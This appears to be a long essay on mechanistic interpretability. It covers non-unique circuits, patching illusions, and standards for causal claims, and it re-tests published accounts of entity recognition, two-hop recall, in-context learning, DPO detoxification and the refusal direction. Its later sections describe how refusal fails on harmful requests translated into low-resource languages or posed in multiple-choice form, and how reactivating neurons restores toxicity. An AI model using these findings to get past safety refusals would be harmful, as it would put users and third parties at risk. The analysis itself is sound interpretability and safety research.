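If either of two components can produce a behaviour, three circuits explain it, since each component works alone and both work together. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted such circuits in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran every possible circuit in it as a separate network, and 85 computed XOR perfectly.

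They then tried to label each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, and found an average of 535.8 consistent sets of labels per circuit. One neuron can have two labels, depending on the cut-off above which we count it as "on". Suppose its activation is the sum of the two inputs, so that it can be 0, 1 or 2. The neuron is an OR gate if the cut-off is 0.5 and an AND gate if it is 1.5.

Méloux and colleagues also started from algorithms instead of circuits, taking two ways of computing XOR and looking for places in the network that matched them under interchange interventions. Both algorithms matched perfectly, in 159 ways altogether, so this approach did not identify a single explanation either.

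As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches for algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. Preferring simpler explanations did not narrow them down to one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates. This suggests that there are so many explanations partly because a circuit for XOR needs to get only four combinations of inputs right.

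Circuits in language models are not unique either, although the tasks are far more demanding. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu et al., 2026) studied copying in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The model reads five random words, a target word, ten more words and then the first five again, and has to continue with the target. The words came from one of four frequency bands, from rare to common, or from a mixture. An automatic search extracted three circuits for each of these five conditions in each model, 75 in total.

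In the largest model, two circuits from the same frequency band shared on average 38.5% of their combined connections, and two from different bands shared 36.6%. Repeating the search therefore changed the circuit almost as much as changing the words did. The circuits still worked about equally well. Across the five models, a circuit's average accuracy on data from another extraction in the same band was between 99.0% and 101.7% of its accuracy on its own data.

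Bayat Makou and colleagues also tested the connections that the search had selected for only one condition. In the largest model, adding them to the connections common to all five conditions raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points in the band they came from and by 73.3 points in the others, so their benefit was hardly specific to that band.

The circuits were not fully interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words were 92.1% accurate on more common words, but circuits found with more common words were only 71.7% accurate on rarer ones. The researchers attribute this to the rare-word circuits being larger. The bands also appeared to share benefits less when the researchers replaced missing activations with averages, but the shared core then worked so badly that the comparison is hard to interpret.

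When testing a circuit, many researchers keep every outgoing connection of a selected component, including connections that the search rejected. In the largest model, this made the common core look 85 percentage points more accurate than it was with only its own connections. A partial account can pass such a test because the test puts back the parts that the account left out.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked the same question about small groups of neurons. The interpretability company Goodfire had shown that removing 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B changed its answer to a riddle from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz used similar two-step questions, such as one where a model must work out that the main character of *The Lion King* is Simba before it can answer "Scar". For each question, he selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with the ones they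 had when the model was asked only the first step ("Who is the main character?").

This made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 10 of 11 questions for Qwen3-1.7B, 10 of 11 for Llama-3.2-1B and 8 of 10 for Gemma-3-1B. Replacing 12 random neurons never did. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. Where replacing the whole group had worked, 3 of 10 questions for Qwen, 7 of 10 for Llama and 7 of 8 for Gemma had two subsets with no neuron in common that each changed the preferred answer.

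### When many circuits are one mechanism

Finding several circuits may only mean that a partial account is too detailed, not that it is wrong. In the example with $A$ and $B$, we can define a coarser variable that is 1 if at least one of the copies is 1. The output depends only on this variable, so an account that names it is correct, while one that names $A$ alone is not. However, we cannot use the coarser account to predict what will happen if someone disables only $A$.

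Yavuz's neurons can be understood in the same way, because the effect of a subset was close to a scaled sum of its neurons' individual effects. Suppose each of 12 neurons reduces the right answer's lead by 1. If the lead is 4, any five neurons will overturn it, so there are enough for two separate groups that can each do it. If the lead is 7, it takes eight neurons, and there aren't enough for two separate groups. Similarly, Yavuz found separate subsets in 13 of the 15 cases where the model's lead was below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 where it was larger, although he chose that cut-off after seeing some of the results. On this reading, the separate subsets push the same total past a threshold, much as different harm detectors add to one refusal signal in the toy model, rather than being rival mechanisms.

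In the Pythia models, induction heads, which continue repeated patterns, were concentrated in the common core that the circuits shared across conditions. In the largest model, this core included all 25 heads with the characteristic attention pattern. Swapping internal activations between frequency bands also gave the expected output at least 94% of the time in every model except the smallest. The explanation that induction heads copy the target therefore holds for all the circuits, but a list of exact connections would describe only one of them. Bayat Makou and colleagues confirmed that their method could detect a real difference by testing it on small transformers trained to use two different rules. They did not look for differences between token positions or between features inside a component.

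A useful coarse explanation is harder to give for the XOR networks. All 85 circuits compute XOR, but saying so only restates the behaviour. The explanation has to identify something that the circuits share between the input and the output, and the labels that Méloux and colleagues found for those intermediate steps conflict.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a way to test whether two models share a mechanism without first describing it. They make variants of each model by altering only components outside its known circuit, which should leave the algorithm unchanged, and then compare internal representations. The score is 0 if a model always resembles its own variants more than it resembles the other model, and 1 if this happens only half the time, meaning the two models are indistinguishable.

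They tried this on six hand-written algorithms for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, with 100 networks for each algorithm. Four of the algorithms sort the list. Pairs of networks with different sorting algorithms scored 0.43 on average, while pairs with one sorting and one counting algorithm averaged 0.01. The score can therefore detect a broad similarity between algorithms that differ in detail. In completing the sentence about Mary and John, GPT-2 models scored 0.13 with Pythia models, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families.

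However, the method depends on the circuits being complete. If a component outside the circuit is a backup, altering it changes the mechanism, so the variants no longer support Sun and Toneva's conclusion.

### Interventions that create their own effect

The tests so far go wrong by leaving something out, but patching can also go wrong by activating a pathway that is normally dormant. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe this as an illusion that affects patching along a direction or a small set of directions. The patch changes the output as though it had changed the feature of interest, but the effect comes through the dormant pathway.

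A small example shows how. Let the input $x$ be 0 or 1, and let the network compute three internal values: $a=x$, $u=x$ and $w=0$. The output is

$$y=a+2w.$$

In ordinary runs, $y$ equals $x$, and $a$ alone determines $y$. The value $u$ contains the right information but does not affect the output. The value $w$ could affect the output, but it is always 0.

Suppose a researcher examines only $u$ and $w$, and patches along the diagonal direction $v=(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$. When $x=1$, the pair $(u,w)$ is $(1,0)$, which has a component of $1/\sqrt{2}$ along $v$. Copying this component into a run where $x=0$ moves the pair from $(0,0)$ to $(0.5,0.5)$. The output becomes $0+2\times0.5=1$, the same as when $x=1$.

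Deleting the component along $v$ gives an equally convincing result. When $x=1$, the deletion moves the pair from $(1,0)$ to $(0.5,-0.5)$, and the output falls to $1-1=0$. The direction passes the tests for both sufficiency and necessity, yet it plays no role in the network's normal computation.

Patching $u$ and $w$ separately reveals the problem, because neither patch changes the output. The output does not depend on $u$, and $w$ is 0 in both runs. Patching the mixture does change it, because $u$ differs between the inputs and the patch converts that difference into a change in $w$.

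The refusal direction passed the same pair of tests, so it too could be an illusion of this kind. In the example, the difference in means between the two inputs points along $u$ and has no effect on the output. A direction found by averaging is therefore less likely to include a dormant part than one found by gradient descent, which searches for whatever changes the output. This gives some reassurance about the original refusal direction, which was found by averaging, but less about the refusal cones, which were found by gradient descent.

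In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue that Makelov and colleagues define an illusion too broadly, because intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet the definition. They attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their interventions, but they credit the examples with moving the field forward.

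According to Méloux and colleagues, one argument in the reply is that the disputed explanations still let people predict and manipulate a model. Someone can control the output through the direction $v$, and an account is correct if it claims only that. It is a mistake to conclude that the network uses $v$ when no one intervenes. Separating the two claims settles much of the disagreement, but not the question of how often such illusions occur in trained models.

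An ablation can mislead even without a dormant pathway. In another experiment, Yavuz gave Qwen3-0.6B questions about capital cities with two possible answers. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the right answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. Zeroing the selected neurons had similar effects on reworded questions and on new ones. By the usual standards, these neurons looked like part of the mechanism for recalling capitals.

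But when Yavuz replaced the neurons' activations with values from other capital questions, the answers hardly changed, because the activations were nearly the same for every question. The model needed that constant signal, but there was no evidence that it carried information about Paris or Stockholm. An account based on these neurons could help explain why the model can answer such questions at all, but not why it chose Paris.

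### Relevance, role and organisation

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three things that a causal experiment might establish. A component is causally relevant if changing it changes the behaviour. Its causal role is the operation it performs. The organisation of the mechanism is how the roles depend on one another. In the example with two copies, setting $A$ to 1 shows that $A$ is causally relevant. Its role is to copy the input, and the organisation is that either copy is enough.

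A causal test can show that a component matters but suggest the wrong role for it. Temporarily silencing one brain region in zebra finches disrupts their singing at once, whereas after permanent damage to the same region, their singing worsens but then recovers. Hu and colleagues explain that the sudden silencing also disturbs downstream circuits, so its effect exaggerates what the region itself does. Self-repair in language models causes the opposite error, because other components compensate for the one removed and the test understates its role.

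An experiment on mice illustrates how a causal test can miss a mechanism's organisation. The mice had to remember a planned movement during a short delay, and both halves of the brain showed preparatory activity. When researchers briefly silenced one half, its activity soon returned to normal, but when they silenced both, activity did not recover by the end of the delay. The two results together, but neither alone, indicate that each half can maintain the plan and restore the other. No study of a single half could have revealed this.

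The evidence is strongest that the refusal direction is relevant to refusal. It is weaker on what role the direction plays, and weakest on how the mechanism is organised, as the effect of Llama-2's system prompt showed.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, also use refusal as an example. They sort claims by the causal ladder of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which separates correlations, the effects of interventions, and counterfactuals about a particular case:

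| Evidence | What it supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Activations predict refusal | Refusal can be read from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Changing activations changes refusal rates | Intervening here affects refusal under the tested conditions | This is the refusal mechanism, or the effect extends to new kinds of prompt |
| A change would have made the model refuse one particular prompt | The change would have caused that refusal | The same change works on other prompts |

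Joshi and colleagues cite Arditi and colleagues as part of a literature that often reports correlations in causal language. The main refusal experiments were interventions, so this criticism does not fit them. The warning in the middle row fits them better. Joshi and colleagues also regard most counterfactual claims as unverifiable without controlled data. This seems too pessimistic for a single prompt, since researchers can rerun a network on the same text with any activation changed. It is harder to know whether the change altered only the intended concept.

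Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, want researchers to publish the assumptions that connect a test result to a mechanism. A paper should state whether its claim is causal, how the evidence is supposed to single out that claim, and what has to be true for the argument to work. It should test at least one of these assumptions and explain what would change if they failed. For activation patching, Lin and Liu list three:

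- The chosen components account for every causal pathway.
- Patching does not activate a dormant pathway.
- The output measure captures the property in question.

Redundancy violates the first of these, the subspace illusion violates the second, and a search for refusal phrases can violate the third. Lin and Liu summarise their case as "validation is not identification", meaning that a high faithfulness score shows that an account fits but doesn't rule out that rival accounts fit too.

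An audit of ten well-known papers found that none had a section on such assumptions. Eight treated a score such as faithfulness as causal support without fully separating the two. The papers were chosen deliberately, so the result doesn't show how common the practice is. A second audit, of 30 papers, also found no such sections, but its two coders read only titles, abstracts and basic publication details, so they would not have seen a section in the main text.

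### Are these standards too strict?

Someone who wants to improve a model might reasonably object that an intervention can work even if nobody knows whether the explanation behind it is unique. Steering, for example, does induce refusals. Méloux and colleagues accept that several incompatible explanations may be tolerable if each one predicts and controls the behaviour. Requiring proof that no other circuit exists could stop useful research, particularly in large models, where nobody can list the alternatives.

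Joshi and colleagues argue that methods that work in one setting often fail in another because the evidence supported a narrower claim than the one made. For example, a classifier may accurately detect a concept in a model's activations even though steering along the direction it uses does not reliably change the model's behaviour. Stating causal assumptions explicitly helps researchers predict when a method that worked in one setting will work in another.

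The standards are also less demanding than the objection implies. Lin and Liu ask for disclosure rather than proof, and "The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability" accepts that several explanations may remain, provided the researcher reports them all. Some of its recommended checks take little effort, such as running the same analysis on versions of the network with randomised weights and counting how often they score at least as well as the real one. If none of 20 randomised versions does, the estimated probability of scoring that well by chance is $1/21$, or just under 5%.

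The paper applied this check, with 100 randomised networks, to classifiers that predict the sentiment of film reviews from the language model BERT. The classifiers did much better than guessing at every layer, but they did not do significantly better at any layer than classifiers trained on the randomised networks. Beating chance was therefore no evidence that BERT had learned to represent sentiment. The paper exempts exploratory work from its requirements because such work is meant to find hypotheses that others can test later.

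## Other behaviours explained by part of a mechanism

Researchers have explained other behaviours by naming a few parts of a network. Later experiments have tested what four of these explanations left out. The four concern why models invent facts about some names but not others, why they fail to combine two facts they know, how they learn from examples in a prompt, and why preference training makes them less toxic. In all four, the named part differs between the contrasted cases. The second of the three conditions for an adequate partial explanation, that the omitted parts make no difference, was harder to establish.

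### Inventing facts about some names and not others

The coarse fact to explain is that Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to answer questions about some names and answers questions about others, sometimes falsely. For example, it replies that it cannot find a record of Michael Batkin when a user asks which sport he plays, but if asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it names a famous one that Karpathy did not write.

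In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for the cause in Gemma 2 2B. They asked the model to complete facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then searched for sparse autoencoder latents that, for all four kinds of name, were active much more often on one group than on the other. One latent they found responds to "12 Angry Men", and another to the invented title "20 Angry Men".

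They tested these latents on the chat version of the model with 100 questions about unknown names. Adding the unknown-entity latent made the model decline almost every question, and removing its direction made it decline far less often. Adding the known-entity latent had a smaller effect, but it led the model to invent facts about a non-existent basketball player called Wilson Brown. Adding the unknown-entity latent also made the heads that normally retrieve facts about a name attend less to that name.

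*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which declines to answer by default. A group of "can't answer" latents activates on any chat prompt, and latents for familiar names suppress it. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answers "Basketball" because his name activates the familiar-name latents. It declines to answer the same question about Michael Batkin, whose name doesn't activate them. When the researchers activated those latents on the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport.

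This explains the invented citation as a misfire. The model recognises Karpathy's name, which weakly activates the familiar-name latents even though the model lacks the information to answer. Suppressing those latents strongly enough made it decline to answer.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their tracing method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases it captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The method takes the model's attention patterns as given, so it cannot explain the changes in attention that Ferrando and colleagues observed. Activating the unknown-name latents failed to make the model decline the question about Michael Jordan, and other interventions worked only when the researchers pushed the latents far beyond their activity on the original prompts.

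The size of these pushes matters in Gemma. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, confirmed that the published latents distinguish known from unknown names and that strong steering works. On 400 questions about unknown names, adding the unknown-entity latent raised the share the model declined to answer from 33% to 79%. They then changed the latent only at the name's last token. Setting it to a high value that it reaches naturally raised the share by 1.5 percentage points, which could have been chance. Setting it to the much higher value that the published steering produces raised the share by 12 points.

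Their more direct test paired 148 questions about unknown names with similar questions about known ones. The model declined 41 more of the unknown questions than of the known ones. If a latent caused this gap, copying its value from one question to the other should close it:

| Latent | Value from unknown name copied into known question | Value from known name copied into unknown question |
|---|---|---|
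| Unknown-entity | Closes 12% of the gap | Closes 7% |
| Known-entity | Closes 5% | Closes 20% |

None of these effects was clearly different from zero. The largest amounts to a net change of eight replies.

Another experiment suggests that the missing information was in the residual stream at the end of the name, but not in the known-entity latent. The model answers more accurately about *Battlefield Play4Free* than about "BFP4F", a rare name for the same game. On 500 such pairs, accuracy was 11.2 points higher with the common name. Copying the whole residual stream at the end of the common name into the question with the rare name raised accuracy by 10.6 points, but copying only the latent's value had no effect.

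The latents therefore meet the first condition but not the second, because the model's reply depends mostly on factors they do not capture. This result does not refute the account of Claude, which involves groups of latents in a different model. But that account also relies on large interventions, so it needs the same test with latents at ordinary values.

A different choice of variable gives better results, but they vary by model. Che and Li also tried a difference-in-means direction between known and unknown names. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying the component along this direction from a question about an unknown name into one about a known name closed 89% of the gap, but the reverse closed only 7%. In Gemma, the figures were 27% and 61%. The Llama pattern would arise if any of several signals could make the model decline to answer, and the Gemma pattern if declining required this signal together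 with others. Self-repair could also have made the 7% an underestimate.

### Knowing two facts but not combining them

A model may complete "The performer of Imagine is" with "John Lennon" and "The spouse of John Lennon is" with "Yoko Ono", but get "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" wrong. The coarse fact to explain is that the model fails on the combined question while succeeding on both parts. The specific wrong answer it gives is a more detailed fact.

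In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) collected 82,020 two-step questions and tested six models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Pythia families. For each model, they excluded questions it could answer by a shortcut, such as completing "The spouse of Imagine is" with "Yoko Ono". To find out which entity an activation represented, they copied the activation into an unrelated prompt that led the model to name and describe that entity.

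When models answered correctly, early layers usually identified John Lennon at the position of "Imagine", middle layers carried information to the end of the prompt, and later layers retrieved the name of his wife, Yoko Ono, there. This suggests that models may fail because they identify Lennon too late, after the layers that could retrieve his wife's name have already run.

Biran and colleagues tested this with back-patching. They took an activation from a later layer, inserted it at the same position in an earlier layer and let the model continue from there, which gave the earlier layers a second chance to retrieve the fact. Depending on the model and the position, the model then correctly answered 32% to 66% of the questions it had previously got wrong.

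These figures are upper estimates of how often late resolution was the cause, because a question counted as repaired if any pair of layers worked. A model with 32 layers has up to 496 pairs, and some may produce the right answer by luck. Comparing back-patching with the same number of arbitrary changes to the activations would show how many repairs were due to luck.

The direct evidence that models resolve the first step later when they fail is also mixed. In Llama 3 8B, the intermediate answer first appeared, on average, at layer 11.9 in failures and layer 8.9 in successes. But in Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B, it appeared slightly earlier in failures than in successes.

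Biran and colleagues could also decode the correct final answer from the activation at the end of the prompt in 33% to 65% of failures. In some of these cases, the model may have completed both steps and then failed to use the result. But the decoding method may overstate how often this happens, because it passes the activation through more layers, which could complete the second step.

Later work supports the idea of an intermediate step but shows that it can fail in more than one way. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Replacing the model's internal representation of Texas with that of California changed its answer from Austin to Sacramento, so the intermediate answer affected the final one. They also found a shortcut operating alongside the two-step route. Testing only the model's failures would not have revealed either result.

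*Back Attention* (2025) traces many failures to a late stage where the model extracts the requested fact and competing answers interfere. It proposes connections that let lower layers read the activations of higher ones. These connections raised accuracy in four models on five datasets. This explanation of the failures predicts the improvement, but the extra computation could also help for other reasons.

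*CaKE* (2025) reports that different failures in Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 need different repairs. In some, the intermediate answer reaches the end of the prompt but is too weak, and back-patching strengthens it. In others, copying information from the first entity's position to the end of the prompt works better, which suggests that the information had not arrived. An explanation based only on when the model completes the first step would not distinguish these failures.

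*Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) instead attributes failures to weak recall of the second step's answer in shallow layers and weak extraction by attention in deeper layers. If shallow layers normally start recalling that answer, the two steps overlap more than the original sequence suggests. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) summarises earlier research as showing that higher layers often fail to use an intermediate answer even when the model has retrieved it correctly.

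Late resolution therefore explains some failures, but not the general fact that models fail to combine facts they know. Biran and colleagues had already written that other pathways probably existed and that they had not explained how the model processes relations such as "spouse of".

### Learning from examples in the prompt

If a prompt lists ten singular nouns with their plurals, followed by an eleventh noun, a language model can usually supply its plural. Researchers call this in-context learning, because the model learns the task from the prompt without any change to its weights.

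*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) argued that induction heads, which continue repeated patterns, play a major role in how both small and large models learn in context. In small models, these heads formed during training at about the time that in-context learning improved, and removing them made it worse.

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. This is different from measuring whether the model can learn a task from ten examples. A model that can't learn a new task may still predict the later words of a novel better because it has already read the characters' names.

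In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) identified another candidate, a set of heads that carry a compact representation of the task, such as turning a country into its capital. When researchers average these heads' outputs over many prompts for a task and add the result to a prompt without useful examples, the model can still perform the task. Some of these heads attend to the answers in the examples, as induction heads might, but don't behave like induction heads on random repeated text.

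In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They scored each head for induction by how much it attended to the correct earlier token in a repeated random sequence. To score it as a function-vector head, they shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples, replaced the head's output with its average for the correct task, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

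The top 2% of heads on the two scores did not overlap in seven models and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the others. But the scores were correlated, and the top heads on one typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on the other. An experiment that removes the best induction heads may therefore also remove heads that carry the task.

The researchers separated the effects by removing induction heads while preserving the top function-vector heads, and vice versa. They tested the models on 19 tasks with ten examples per prompt. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing the induction heads reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads did. Removing the function-vector heads reduced it substantially, and the gap widened as models grew. In the 70-million-parameter model, the two kinds of head had similar effects, so researchers studying only small models could easily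 have missed the difference.

The results were different for the measure that Olsson and colleagues had used, the advantage at the 500th token. In models with at least 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected this advantage more than removing function-vector heads did, although the difference shrank in larger models. The original account therefore explains this advantage better than it explains the coarse fact for which people often cite it.

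Induction heads may also help explain how models acquire the ability. In the Pythia models, they appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 in training, when accuracy on the example-based tasks began to rise. Function-vector heads appeared around step 16,000, and many had started as induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt suspect that induction heads, which are simpler, help models learn the more complex function-vector heads, and they suggest testing this by removing induction heads during training. A model could need a part to learn an ability even if it no longer needs that part to use the ability later.

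The newer account is also incomplete. It identifies heads that carry a representation of the task, but doesn't explain how the model infers the task from examples or how later layers apply it. The experiment that removed induction heads kept the heads that ranked highly on both scores, so it could not measure what induction contributes inside those heads.

### Becoming less toxic after preference training

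GPT-2 Medium often continues a provocative prompt with insults or obscenities, but does so less often after preference training. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) investigated what this training had changed inside the model. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), a form of preference training that keeps the model close to its original behaviour, with 24,576 pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations. Training reduced the average toxicity score on 1,199 provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.208, on a scale from 0 to 1.

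They first trained a simple classifier to find a toxicity direction in the last layer, then looked for MLP neurons that write along it. These "toxic neurons" promote insults and swear words when active.

Training had barely changed the toxic neurons' weights, but small changes in earlier layers had moved the residual stream away from the values that activate these neurons, so they were less active. Lee and colleagues concluded that the model had learned to bypass its toxic neurons but kept the ability to produce toxic text. When they made some of these neurons easier to activate, toxicity returned to about its original level.

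This test shows that the neurons can make the trained model toxic again, but not how much of the original improvement came from reducing their activity. Activating them strongly enough could bring the toxicity back even if training had reduced it mainly in other ways.

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, measured the neurons' contribution directly. They took a model before training and set only its toxic neurons to their average activations after training. If bypassing these neurons explained the improvement, this change alone should have reproduced most of it. In GPT-2 Medium, it lowered the toxicity score from 0.545 to 0.465, while full training lowered it to 0.210. (The scores differ from those of Lee and colleagues because the two studies used different toxicity classifiers.) The neurons therefore accounted for

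$$\frac{0.545-0.465}{0.545-0.210}\approx 24\%$$

of the reduction. Their share was smaller in three newer models:

| Model | 256 most toxic neurons | All neurons that became less toxic |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 23.9% | 121% |
| Mistral-7B | 16.5% | 117% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.1% | 85% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.5% | 94% |

The rest of the reduction came from small changes spread across the MLP neurons. Yang and colleagues divided the neurons that became less toxic into four groups by whether their output pointed towards or away from toxicity and whether their activation was normally positive or negative. Activations fell in neurons pointing towards toxicity and rose in those pointing away from it. The original account had considered only one of these groups.

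The last column supports the new account less strongly than it seems to, because Yang and colleagues chose neurons whose contribution to toxicity training had reduced, and the four groups together contain just over half of all MLP neurons. The total exceeds 100% in two models probably because the test left out the neurons that had changed in the opposite direction. The test confirms that the toxicity direction measures something relevant to the output, but it would have tested the groups more strongly if the researchers had chosen the neurons without knowing how their activations changed.

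The new account also explains more of the reduction, but it loses most of the old one's simplicity. The old explanation, that training quiets 256 neurons, is short but accounts for little of the effect in Llama. The new one, that training shifts about half the neurons slightly away from toxicity, accounts for most of the effect but does little to explain why each neuron changed as it did.

Lee and colleagues were still right that the toxic neurons survive training almost unchanged and that small changes throughout the network affect them. This can help explain why toxic behaviour is easy to restore. But they were wrong to treat the bypassed neurons as the main reason toxicity had fallen.

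### Why some accounts held up better

Each account survives in a narrower form:

| Behaviour | What still holds | What later tests contradicted |
|---|---|---|
| Declining to answer about unknown names | Two latents distinguish known from unknown names, and strong steering with them changes replies | In Gemma, the ordinary value of either latent largely determines the reply |
| Failing to combine two facts | Models can use an intermediate answer, and resolving it late may cause some failures | Late resolution is the general cause |
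| Learning from examples | Induction heads copy patterns and help with later text | They are the main cause of example-based learning in larger models |
| Becoming less toxic | Toxic neurons remain after training and can restore toxicity | Reducing their activity causes most of the improvement |

The accounts of unknown names and toxicity failed the same kind of test. The original experiments changed a part's value enough to alter the model's behaviour. Later experiments set the part to a value it normally has in the contrasting case, and most of the effect disappeared. A large change can show that a part is able to affect the output, but to explain ordinary behaviour, the part must have that effect at the values it normally takes.

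The account of two-step recall needed less correction because Biran and colleagues described only one pathway and said there were probably others. When CaKE distinguished several kinds of failure, it added detail they had left open. The induction-head account had a different problem. Its measure of in-context learning did not match the ability many later researchers wanted to explain.

An account can also pass a test with ordinary values. Che and Li examined 147 latents that earlier researchers had linked to subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M, such as choosing "is" after "the nurse" and "are" after "the nurses". Copying the latents' values between singular and plural prompts with new nouns transferred about 95% of the difference in the model's preference, in both directions. This account had the advantages of covering a narrow choice between two verb forms in a very small model and of using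 many latents at six places in the network instead of one latent at one place. Bayat Makou and colleagues studied agreement in five Pythia models and found circuits that differed in their connections but worked across common and rare words, so a coarse account of agreement need not depend on one exact circuit.

Even the agreement result depended on how the researchers changed the activations. When they used a method that matched the requested latent values more closely, copying values from singular prompts into plural ones transferred only 80% of the difference, although copying from plural to singular still transferred 98%. Later layers take the residual stream as input rather than the sparse autoencoder's latents, and the two methods changed the stream differently.

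Che and Li ran a similar test on a refusal direction, computed with Arditi and colleagues' method. Setting the component along this direction at one token to its average for refused prompts raised refusals by 29 percentage points. Setting it to its average for answered prompts lowered refusals by only 6 points, while removing the direction at every layer and position lowered them by 45. So the refusal direction, unlike the entity latents, has a clear effect at ordinary values, but no single token accounts for most of its role in maintaining a refusal.

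## Predicting and changing behaviour with an incomplete account

Researchers found the refusal direction using short English requests that a model could answer in any form. Studies published in 2026 tested the account on prompts in Yoruba, multiple-choice tests and messages about suicidal thoughts. In each setting, we can ask whether the component along the direction is still associated with refusal, and whether someone who knew only the direction could have predicted the result.

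### Harmful requests in other languages

In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) paired each of 385 harmful requests from AdvBench with a harmless request of the same structure and length. They tested three chat models on these pairs in 18 languages, grouped into four tiers by the amount of available training data. With ordinary translation, Llama-3.1-8B complied with about 8% of the harmful requests in the top tier, which includes English and Spanish, and with over 70% in the bottom two. The higher figure may be inflated, because the study counted any coherent reply as compliance unless the WildGuard classifier labelled it a refusal, even if the model had misunderstood the request.

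Earlier research found that a refusal direction computed from English prompts also controls refusal in other languages. This finding alone can't predict how well refusal works in each language, because the direction can trigger refusals only if harmful requests produce a large enough component along it. Ifebi and colleagues measured the gap between harmful and harmless requests along one direction. In Llama, the average gap in other languages was 27% of the gap in English, compared with 55% in Qwen2.5-7B and 62% in Aya-Expanse-8B. Llama also complied most broadly. In the lowest tier of languages, the gap was close to zero in all three models.

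The direction may look more universal than it is, because the researchers adjusted it to keep the gap large in other languages as well as in English. They also measured activations without changing them. Raising the component to its usual English value on a translated request would test whether the weak signal causes the compliance.

It is less clear where the signal gets lost. Classifiers trained separately for each language could usually distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, except in some of the lowest-tier languages. Ifebi and colleagues conclude that the models often detect harm without the signal reaching the threshold for refusal. But a classifier can pick up information that the model doesn't use. When the researchers sorted the failures by cause, most had weak harm and refusal signals, and none had a well-represented harm signal but a suppressed refusal signal.

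### A fixed answer format

*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* compares open-ended and multiple-choice versions of 3,668 questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and hacking. Llama-3.1-8B refused a substantial share of the open-ended versions but almost none of the multiple-choice ones, which required it to choose a lettered option. Its multiple-choice accuracy was about the same on questions it usually refused in open-ended form as on the rest, so a multiple-choice score measures the model's knowledge but not whether it would refuse to share it.

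In Llama, the refusal direction tracked this difference. Llama's activations had a cosine similarity of 0.11 to 0.12 with the direction on questions it refused in most open runs, but below 0.04 on the multiple-choice versions of the same questions, close to the 0.03 for harmless prompts. Qwen3-8B refused few questions and its similarities were near zero in both formats, so the direction explained little.

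The study also looked for a cause by disabling the ten attention heads in Llama that most favoured the answer letters. This lowered the probability of the correct letter from about 77% to 65% and raised the probability of "I", which usually opens a refusal, from under 1% to about 5%. Disabling random heads had little effect on either. The study concludes that choosing a letter competes with refusing. But the probabilities of all possible next tokens must add up to 1, so lowering one always raises others. The test with random heads doesn't rule out this explanation, because it left the letter's probability almost unchanged. A better comparison would lower that probability by the same amount in some other way and check whether "I" gained as much.

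Anyone who measured the component on the translated requests or the multiple-choice questions could have predicted many of Llama's replies. Knowing the direction without measuring the component would not have been enough, because the account leaves out how the network computes the component from the prompt, and the new settings affected that computation.

### Replying to people who describe suicidal thoughts

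In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) studied a setting where refusal itself can do harm. They gave eight models about 3,200 social-media posts concerning suicidal thoughts or self-harm. One language-model judge decided whether each reply engaged with the person, and another checked the reply for 29 possible problems, such as ignoring distress or giving inaccurate information.

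The researchers computed refusal directions from ordinary harmful and harmless instructions, leaving out any that mentioned suicide or self-harm. The directions still predicted which posts a model would refuse. In Llama-3.1-8B, a randomly chosen refused post had a larger component along the refusal direction than a randomly chosen answered one 88% to 93% of the time, depending on the dataset. In Phi-4-mini, the range was 73% to 90%.

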